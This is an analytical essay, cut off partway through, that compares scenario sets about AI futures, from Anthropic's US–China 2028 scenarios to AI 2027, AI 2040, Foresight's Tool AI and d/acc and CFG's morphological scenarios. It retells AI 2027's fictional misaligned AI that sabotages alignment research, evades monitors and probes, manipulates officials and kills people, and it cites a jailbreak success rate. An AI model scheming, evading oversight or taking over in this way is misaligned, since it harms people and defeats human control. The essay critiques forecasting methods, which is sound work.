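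The two scenarios differ in the size of the American lead, but by less than the paper's tone suggests. Anthropic estimates that the best American systems were already "at least several months" ahead in May 2026. In the neck-and-neck scenario, American models are still a few months ahead in 2028, which is roughly the same lead.

The post that introduces the paper gives a much darker version of the scenario, in which Chinese firms catch up with and even overtake America, authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI, and the best models make "automated repression at scale" possible. In the paper, the scenario doesn't include Chinese firms overtaking America or describe any repression. It ends with China's leaders holding significant influence over the markets that run on Chinese infrastructure, which is serious for those countries but different from what the post describes.

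### Who prefers which world

The size of the lead between American and Chinese models is a neutral axis by the test of two people with opposed values. An American and a Chinese official with the same information could agree on its size, provided they first agreed on a measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. The officials would still disagree about which world was better. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and faults the company for urging tougher measures instead of dialogue. A larger American lead looks like the better outcome only to readers who already want America to win, and the paper is addressed to policymakers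 in Washington.

Anthropic prefers a long American lead because powerful AI may remove a limit on authoritarian governments, which have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that people alone could not have managed. This is a good reason to care about who has powerful AI, but a weaker one for preferring a long American lead. In that scenario China still gets each new capability a year or two later, in 2029 or 2030, so the lead would only delay the risk to its citizens.

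The lead also comes with faster growth, safer networks, stronger alliances and protection for civil liberties. It could plausibly make networks safer, since defenders who get a new tool long before attackers do have time to fix their systems. It is harder to see how the lead would speed up growth. American companies have the best models in both scenarios, so an American hospital could buy the same excellent diagnostic software in either. The neck-and-neck scenario doesn't mention how the American economy is doing.

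### What the pair leaves out

In both scenarios, transformative AI, which Anthropic likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", has arrived by 2028. Armed forces deploy new AI capabilities within weeks, the world divides into an American camp and a Chinese one, and AI systems do what their owners want. Neither scenario includes a loss of control like the one in the UK government's Take-Off.

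Policy and outcome also move together, so half of the possible combinations are missing:

| | American lead of 12 to 24 months | China a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **US tightens its controls** | Anthropic's commanding lead | Chinese labs find other ways round the controls, make better chips or learn to need fewer of them |
| **US does not tighten them** | American labs pull away because they have more money, more chips and better AI to do their research | Anthropic's neck-and-neck world |

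Anthropic discusses the top right corner and rejects it. It sees little evidence that China's efforts to make its own advanced chips will succeed, and it argues that better algorithms can't replace compute, because finding them takes compute too. Some of its own evidence supports the bottom left corner. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China makes up part of that shortfall through smuggling and remote access, so tighter controls might still matter a great deal. Readers can't tell from these two scenarios, because the controls work in one and the US never tries them in the other. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson's advice to keep scenarios separate from strategy is meant to prevent this problem.

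The scenarios leave out other combinations too. A US government with a long lead could turn AI on its own citizens, since the point about human enforcers applies to any state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems well aware of this. According to the technology news site The Decoder, his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of "AI-powered tyranny". The US could also use a long lead to slow down on its own, an option raised in the newsletter essay *America First*. And two countries with equally good models could reach agreements that work.

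### Does a lead make cooperation likelier?

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. It argues that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects a large lead to give Washington something to bargain with. The company adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers tried a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American reference models did so for 8%.

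The argument about pressure has a gap, because the few labs at the frontier in the commanding-lead scenario, all American, would still be racing each other. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A long national lead would make it easier for a government to give that support but would not ensure that it did.

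A large lead also does not guarantee bargaining power. A country that is two years behind has a lot to gain from a deal, but it may suspect that the deal will keep it in second place. One of Anthropic's own examples is a deal between near equals. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report, cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to show that verification can work. The US and the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1987, when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. On AI, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is much less than a verified agreement to slow down, but those steps did not require a commanding lead, since they came four months after Anthropic had put the American lead at several months.

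Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead makes the world safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he quotes a theoretical paper on AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. They found that when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. This is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the number of teams in a race and not the distance between them. Ding's stronger argument is the practical one that tighter chip controls will themselves damage cooperation, especially if monitoring devices built into chips prove useful for checking that countries are keeping their promises. He allows that the controls might be worth this damage, but thinks Anthropic should have mentioned it.

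The best argument for a lead is probably that it gives the leading country time to make AI safer. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it to work on alignment. A lead of 12 to 24 months is about that long. But using that time would use up the lead, and in Anthropic's scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

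### Ding's other objections

Ding lists seven assumptions behind the paper and compares its confidence to religious dogma. The most obvious assumption is that there are only two futures, one with democratic AI under American leadership and one in which authoritarian AI prevails. He agrees that AI surveillance is a real concern but thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He sees the same technological determinism that once led people to expect the internet to spread democracy, except that now the technology is expected to spread repression.

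He also doubts that the technology divides neatly by country. Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. The neck-and-neck scenario already includes some of this mixing, since its Chinese models depend on American chips and continued access to American models.

His objection about speed matters more for policy. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new AI within weeks, whereas Ding's historical research suggests that a technology this general takes decades to change an army or an economy. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, he argues, chip controls do less good and more harm, because China has time to build an advanced chip industry that the controls can't restrict. Ding also disputes that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having large providers such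 as Alibaba Cloud. That suggests another scenario the paper leaves out, in which Chinese models are as good as American ones but Chinese organisations are slow to use them.

Both sides can point to real cases, partly because they have different uses of AI in mind. A few skilled people can run software that finds security flaws. The makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Reorganising an army's supply lines requires far more people to change how they work. The assumption that AI will be put to use quickly is therefore fairly safe for hacking, but much less safe for the broad shift in economic and military power in the neck-and-neck scenario.

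Ding is less convincing when he mocks the date. He notes that Amodei wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and jokes that it is always two years away. One reader who had learned a lot from Ding's book on the spread of technology replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously the possibility that AI would improve massively in a short time. The reader has a point. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors.

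Anthropic never claimed that its two scenarios cover every possible future, which is the best reply to the criticism that it offers only two. It calls them "hypothetical" and says they illustrate how today's policy choices can shape 2028. The paper is openly a work of advocacy. Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Someone arguing for a policy may reasonably describe the world with and without it. Even Bauschard, a critic, accepts that the US can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression.

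This reply answers only one of the objections, because an argument for a policy still has to be right about what the policy would do. Anthropic also does more than illustrate when it concludes that policymakers' decisions this year "will determine the future of transformative AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes the paper as offering a choice between an American lead and an era under authoritarian rules, and most readers will probably remember it that way.

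### An earlier set with franker labels

Three years earlier, Anthropic had published scenarios it called optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. These are better constructed than the 2028 scenarios, though their names suggest a cruder set.

The scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) differ on the factual question of how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, the training methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough focused scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system much more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one.

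The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are loaded, but they don't describe outcomes. AI could still do harm in the optimistic case, through misuse, mass automation or shifts in power between countries, and people in the pessimistic case could realize their situation in time and stop. Anthropic warned that realizing it in time would be hard, because a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

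Anthropic also kept its own strategy separate from the scenarios. No decision by the US government or AI companies can change how hard the problem is. Anthropic considered what it should do in each of the three cases and chose a mix of research that would be useful in all of them, including work to find out which one is true. It might shift its efforts towards helping policymakers if the optimistic case turned out to be true, and would gather evidence and warn others if the pessimistic one did.

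Combining two sizes of American lead with three levels of alignment difficulty gives six possible worlds. If alignment is easy, the size of the lead mostly affects who holds power. If alignment is impossible, a lead is useful only because it gives time to stop AI development, and the paper on 2028 has no scenario in which anyone needs to stop.

### Benefits in one essay, dangers in another

Amodei has divided the subject differently in his own writing, with one essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and another on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The second essay describes a "rite of passage" that would test humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless people intervened quickly and well, and Quartz said it read like a threat assessment.

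Both essays start from the same technology, though one reads as a bright scenario and the other as a dark one. The phrase about a country of geniuses in a data centre comes from the essay on benefits, and Quartz counted it 12 times in the essay on dangers. That data centre could produce both cures and engineered diseases in the same year. Because the essays divide one future into its welcome and unwelcome consequences, a reader has to combine them to work out which circumstances would bring more cures and fewer weapons. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In the second part of his essay on pacing, he says the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

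Anthropic's later scenarios of 2026 are closer to that view. *When AI builds itself* describes three futures that differ in how far AI takes over AI research. In the first, which Anthropic thinks unlikely, progress stalls while today's models spread through the economy. In the second, which it thinks is where things are heading, AI does most of the research while people still choose its direction. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic leaves open whether alignment succeeds in the third future. The systems might solve alignment themselves, or small faults might grow from one generation to the next until people lose control.

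The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) is sympathetic to the June report and suggests that the arms control the report calls for may be imperative, though hard to achieve. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) mentions a December 2025 blog post in which OpenAI called this process potentially dangerous if researchers don't share what they know.

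In September, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* set out three more scenarios, this time for the US economy. AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030 in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32.4% in the extreme one. The scenarios are ordered by the size of AI's effect on the economy, not by how good the outcome is. The extreme scenario has by far the most wealth, but unemployment is above the level of a typical recession, knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%, and workers' share of income drops from about 60% to 45%.

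*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the underlying model in full. The model leaves out policy responses and catastrophic risks. The three scenarios are also open to Ramirez, Lang and Peterson's complaint about forecasters who run one model with low, medium and high inputs. But the inputs don't have to move together. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge work without it. Readers of the online version can enter their own expectations for capability and adoption separately, for example to model an economy with highly capable AI that few firms use.

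## AI 2027 and AI Pathways

Two projects from 2025 each offer a pair of AI futures. *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors for the nonprofit AI Futures Project, tells a single story that splits into a disastrous ending and a more hopeful one, with most of the world the same in both. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* instead describes two different worlds that are both meant to be good.

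### The story up to the vote

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. In early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China's government starts merging Chinese AI companies' research under one firm, DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2. By March, Agent-3 can do the work of the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

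Agent-4 doesn't have the goals OpenBrain intended. The company wants its models to be honest, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few checkable areas it can't distinguish honest answers from answers that look honest. Agent-4 comes to value AI research and its own influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when someone adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting effort into sabotage. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the New York Times, and the White House sets up a joint committee of company leaders and officials to oversee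 OpenBrain. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the two endings differ in which side wins.

### Race and slowdown

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running and applies a few quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying, and it uses the rivalry with China to justify a huge build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The treaty is really a bargain between the two misaligned systems, and Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both. Consensus-1 kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030, when they are in the way of its factories.

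In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the model down. OpenBrain brings in outside alignment experts, who build Safer-1, a model that has to reason in readable English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Its goals are still wrong, but it can't plot without someone noticing. The researchers use it to test training methods until they produce Safer-2, which has the right goals.

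Meanwhile, the president forces five trailing American companies to close their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. Safer-4, a superintelligence, strikes a deal with DeepCent's misaligned system by offering it some of the resources of space. The AI systems later help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and countries join a world government that the US plainly controls.

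| | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence arrives** | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| **Public can use it** | By mid-2028 | A smaller version from May 2028 |
| **A million new robots a month** | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| **Treaty with China** | 2029 | July 2028 |
| **Who holds power** | People on paper, AI systems in practice | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |
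| **Goals of the leading AI** | Research, resources and its own survival | Those that the committee approves |

The slowdown in AI 2027 is very short. Superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending, and the president soon chooses a strategy that Safer-3 sums up as "We win, they lose". Some researchers beg for more time in April 2028 but don't get it.

The speed of adoption hardly differs either. Both endings describe the economy of 2028 in nearly the same words. AI systems in government manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", growth is enormous, and new medicines arrive every week. The main difference is that American drug regulators remain very slow in the race ending, while superintelligent assistants speed them up in the slowdown ending, so if anything AI spreads faster in the slowdown. By 2029 both worlds have cures for many diseases,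 a generous basic income and peace with China, and someone living then would struggle to tell which ending they were in.

The endings therefore differ mainly in whether the AI is aligned, which is a loaded axis. They also pair the decision to slow down with successful alignment, so no ending shows the committee slowing down and alignment failing anyway. That outcome is easy to imagine from the story, because AI systems write most of the tests that Safer-4 has to pass and the researchers know they have only one chance to get it right.

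AI 2027 cannot include an ending in which the committee races and all goes well, because the story shared by both endings has already established that Agent-4 is misaligned. The committee members don't know that, so they have to consider the possibility that the warnings are false alarms and a pause would hand the lead to China for nothing. Readers never see that outcome, so the decision looks easier to them than it would to a real committee.

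### A hopeful ending that nobody recommends

The two endings of AI 2027 differ in who holds power, but mostly because the AI is aligned in one and not in the other. In both, the leading AI answers to very few people or to none. The government merges the rival companies only in the slowdown ending.

It includes some safeguards against a takeover by members of the committee. All members can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, and both main parties get equal access to it for the 2028 election. But *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee later gives up its control, perhaps after a member alerts Congress, or uses the AI to end democracy, and it calls both outcomes plausible. Researchers on AI-enabled coups study the second danger in detail. This is a third branch of the story, and it depends on a structural factor, but *AI 2027* discusses it in a few paragraphs rather than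 as a full ending.

People disagree about whether the slowdown ending is a good one. The short summary of *AI 2027* calls the committee's use of its power "largely good for the world". The introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the story as ending in "human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power", and a Chinese official would presumably agree with that description.

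The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, threw the result away and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises. AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown ending. It endorses the choice to slow down, but not many of the choices that follow. It presents the ending as a way people might "muddle through" with luck, hard work on alignment and decent people winning power struggles, and acknowledges that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and invites both companies to write a scenario of their own.

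AI 2027 separates forecast from advice more carefully than Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 do, but the separation is easy to miss. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes the project as "rigorously researched science fiction", and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, rewrote the text to make it engaging. A reader who clicks on one of the two coloured endings will probably assume the second is the one to aim for.

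### How the forecast has held up

When AI 2027 was published, its co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

They have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the story had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for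 programming.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. They also gave a simple way to calculate when AI will be able to replace programmers at the leading companies. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up these programmers, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that *u* is 2 now, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* will be about 20 when AI can replace the programmers. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

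The date depends a lot on the starting speed-up, which is hard to measure. A study by METR, whose task lengths the British government cites, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 4, which is probably too high. If the other numbers stay the same, starting from 1.2 moves the date to 2029 and starting from 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

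AI 2027's predictions about events have been less accurate than its predictions about the speed of AI progress. Lifland and his colleagues think they were right about the automation of coding in early 2026. But a survey had not found the growth in public concern about AI that they predicted, and China had apparently not merged its AI projects by August, whereas in the scenario it begins to do so in mid-2026. The error about China matters for the scenario's endings. DeepCent gets to within two months of OpenBrain partly because the Chinese government gave it nearly all the country's computing power. That two-month gap is the main argument for racing, and a committee with a longer lead could be more cautious.

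### Later scenarios from the same group

The AI Futures Project and its collaborators have changed some of the factors that *AI 2027* fixed. In October 2025 the group published a scenario by Alex Kastner in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the number of leading companies. OpenBrain dominates the American race in *AI 2027*, but several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the new scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind.

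The largest of these later projects, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan spreads power among more companies and countries and requires AI companies to be open about everything except their models' trained parameters. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums it up as an arms control deal. Change is still very rapid. By the mid-2030s, the economy doubles in size about once a year, and just 8% of Americans still have paid jobs.

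Unlike the slowdown ending, *AI 2040* therefore reaches a better outcome by changing structural factors, namely the pace of progress, the number of organisations at the frontier and how much outsiders can see. It is unclear whether governments would ever agree to it. One reader commented on the launch post that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that the plan omits the obvious possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* included something close to that. Kokotajlo accepts that his audience may not listen, but told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good".

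### The case for and against one detailed story

Unlike a label such as "AI-Dystopia", a detailed story makes claims about causes that other people can check. Someone who doubts that AI could take over has to say which step in *AI 2027* fails. Perhaps the company would notice the sabotage sooner, or officials would not trust Agent-5 so readily. Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited readers to write their own version from wherever the story first seemed wrong, and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

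Detail also makes a forecast possible to grade. AI 2027 predicts that China will merge its AI projects in 2026, which can be proved right or wrong, unlike the British government's capability scores. Kokotajlo's shorter scenario from 2021 got many things wrong but correctly predicted chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million. Having a written path also let him work out, in August, what date would result if events in AI 2027 moved at 75% of their original speed.

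However, a long story is very unlikely to come true as written. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge this, describing their story as one of many possible futures. They think that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

A scenario can be useful for planning even if it is unlikely. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The planners look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. *AI 2027* meets the last two criteria, and it meets the first for anyone who thinks AI might soon automate AI research.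 But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also want forecasters to show how different decisions would change what happens, and *AI 2027*, with its single pair of endings, can do this for only one decision.

A more serious weakness is that the story settles important questions before the vote. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models switch from reasoning in readable English to long strings of numbers that people can't interpret, which makes Agent-4's plans hard to detect. In a note beside the story, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if models kept reasoning mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". So one technical choice, made seven months before the vote, may affect the outcome as much as the vote does. Most readers will remember the vote, because that is where they get to choose.

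Both endings of AI 2027 also assume the same rapid adoption of AI. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, an objection that would apply equally to both endings.

Critics sometimes dismiss a whole scenario because of one bad part. *Superintelligence soon*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, proposes the rule that if a key premise is plainly absurd, so is everything else, and applies it to *AI 2040*. This is fair when the rest of the scenario depends on the premise. If the US and China would never agree to a verified slowdown, not much of *AI 2040* remains plausible. But the rule would be a poor one for *AI 2027*, because its prediction about China's AI projects has failed so far, while its prediction about coding has done well.

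### Two hopeful futures

The Foresight Institute's project describes two futures set in 2035, neither of which ends badly. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two reports after interviewing experts. Foresight's *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls the futures starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements", but the project's front page presents both as desirable and realistic. Foresight complains that people constantly discuss the risks of AI but rarely describe a future they would like to live in. *AI in 2035*, an essay by a different author, makes the same complaint and offers its own hopeful vision.

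In the Tool AI future, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. These tools are meant to deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI) without the danger of losing control of it. People still lose income as machines take over more of the work, so national and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. One commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post noted that this gives people income and influence even if they have no wages. Poverty remains a problem in the scenario despite these payments.

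The other future is called d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Society speeds up technology that protects people and shares control of it widely. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money by storing power and stabilising the electricity grid, and they can run on their own if the grid fails. AI software shifts demand between the grid, shared batteries and electric cars. Local farms and seed co-operatives add to the food supply without replacing large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, commercial work and prediction markets, which makes them less dependent on any one institution.

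Falling costs and new sources of income make this possible. The successful projects in the scenario sell services to the existing grid instead of trying to leave it. The main trade-off is what Petrini and Erkers call "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can pay for several days of backup power while poor ones still lose power when the grid goes down.

Two people with opposed values could easily disagree about which of these futures is better. Someone who mainly fears machines that act on their own would choose Tool AI, and someone who mainly fears powerful governments and companies would choose d/acc. The difference between the two futures is therefore neutral by the test used for the British scenarios. The futures also differ in structure, whereas the two endings of *AI 2027* mostly do not.

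But they aren't opposite ends of one axis. Tool AI is mainly about what AI systems can do by themselves, and d/acc is mainly about who builds and controls technology. These two factors make a grid:

| | A few organisations control leading AI | Many organisations control leading AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems are tools** | A few closely supervised companies supply tools to everyone | Tool AI and d/acc together |
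| **AI systems act on their own** | The world of *AI 2027* | Communities and companies each run their own agents |

Erkers discussed combining the two pathways on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The combination is attractive but would be hard to maintain, because someone would have to stop developers from turning tools into agents, and that is much easier with five developers than with five thousand. Foresight's pair is useful because it shows this kind of conflict between two things that many people want, which a pair with one good and one bad future would not show.

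### How the hopeful futures could fail

The design's weakness is that both stories have to assume their own conditions hold. Some of the details are also doubtful. The same commenter, who has done research on small nuclear reactors, objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing several days of electricity, that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise. The d/acc scenario partly accounts for the point about batteries, since only richer communities in it can afford long backups. But if storage stays expensive, most places are as fragile as before.

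A more basic problem for Tool AI is that agents are useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026". Even if Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, a company that built only tools would now be giving up something its competitors already have. Wack's team at Shell listed the miracles their optimistic oil scenario required. A similar list for Tool AI would start with a reason for every leading developer to hold back and a way to check that they did.

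Foresight has partly answered this. Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The commenter found this surprising, because only one of 39 people had voted for a ban on AI agents in the commenter's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone from the project replied that the experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and might have reacted very differently to a permanent version. On this view, people could still develop AGI later, once they had learned to live with the tools and set up institutions to manage it.

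That makes Tool AI more plausible, since a ten-year pause is easier to imagine than a permanent ban. It also makes Tool AI less of an alternative to the futures in *AI 2027*, because a society that eventually builds AGI still has to align it and decide who controls it. That society would do so later and better prepared, which is also the purpose of the delay in *AI 2040*.

Foresight worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each future, and offered $5,000 for the best comments. If forecasters consider the milestones for Tool AI unlikely, the world is probably not on that path. Readers would still need two more scenarios: one in which a country plans for tools but gets agents, and one in which a country spreads powerful technology widely and attackers make better use of it than defenders.

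## Scenarios built on who controls AI: the Centre for Future Generations and RAND

Foresight's two hopeful futures differ partly in how many organisations control leading AI. Two sets of scenarios from mid-2025 focus on that factor. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which sees the European Union as particularly vulnerable, combined it with the speed of progress. RAND, writing mainly for American policymakers, combined it with which countries gain power. In both sets, AI can turn out well or badly whether a few organisations control it or many do. CFG started with far more variety than its ten finished stories contain, and some of its reasons for cutting the rest are weak.

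### Five scenarios on two axes

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, chart five scenarios by speed and concentration. On the speed axis, either AI automates enough AI research to bring rapid progress towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and narrower systems take over. The concentration axis runs from one dominant developer to many competing ones. Each scenario splits into two endings, and nearly all of the ten stories stop between 2028 and 2032. The axes are "not precisely defined" and the placements approximate, but the stories suggest roughly this arrangement:

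| Scenario | Speed | Initial yearly growth in computing power for the largest training run | Who develops leading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slow | 2.5 times | Many developers, including makers of open models |
| Big AI | Moderate | 3 times | Five American companies |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 3.25 times | A few American and Chinese companies, under growing government control |
| Arms race | Fast | 3.25 times | One state-backed project in each of the two countries |
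| Take-off | Fastest | 3.5 times | One leading company in each country, with open models not far behind |

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose the growth rates to fit the stories, and warns that more computing power doesn't translate directly into more capable AI. It also estimated future scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, where the solution a system starts with scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, and CFG treats about 1.7 as the point where AI can do the research by itself. Reaching 1.7 would take four or five years in the fast scenarios, where scores rise by 0.2 to 0.25 a year, and roughly ten to twenty in the gradual ones, where they rise by 0.05 to 0.1.

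The concentration axis is harder to use because it doesn't specify whether to count developers or countries. In Big AI, five companies share the market, but all of them are American. In Arms race, two countries each have a single project. Big AI is therefore the less concentrated of the two if you count developers, but the more concentrated if you count countries. One end of the axis is a single dominant developer, but none of the five scenarios begins with one.

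### The nine factors behind the chart

The chart is a simplification for readers. CFG's team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, then kept nine that seemed as independent as possible. Each factor could be true or false, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. The UK government had also used this method, called morphological analysis, and CFG took the British scenarios as support for choosing it.

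By the test of two well-informed people with opposed values, six of the nine factors are neutral:

| Factor | What "true" means | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably carries out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs | Neutral |
| Automated research | AI can make AI research at least three times faster | Neutral |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | Neutral |
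| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one | Neutral |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 operations | Neutral |
| Safety treaty | At least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most powerful AI | Neutral |
| Guardrails | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse | Loaded |
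| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developers' goals even when people can no longer judge its work | Loaded |
| Escalating rivalry | The US and China both launch huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI | Loaded |

The treaty is the hardest case to judge. International cooperation was a loaded axis in the British scenarios, but CFG's treaty would stop companies from building AI above a certain level, or allow only designated international ones to do so. A fully informed person who expects AI to cure diseases could still oppose such a treaty.

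Of the 512 combinations, 384 are mixed on the three loaded factors, so scenarios drawn from this list did not have to divide into good and bad futures.

### How 512 combinations became ten stories

CFG describes four kinds of combination that it left out:

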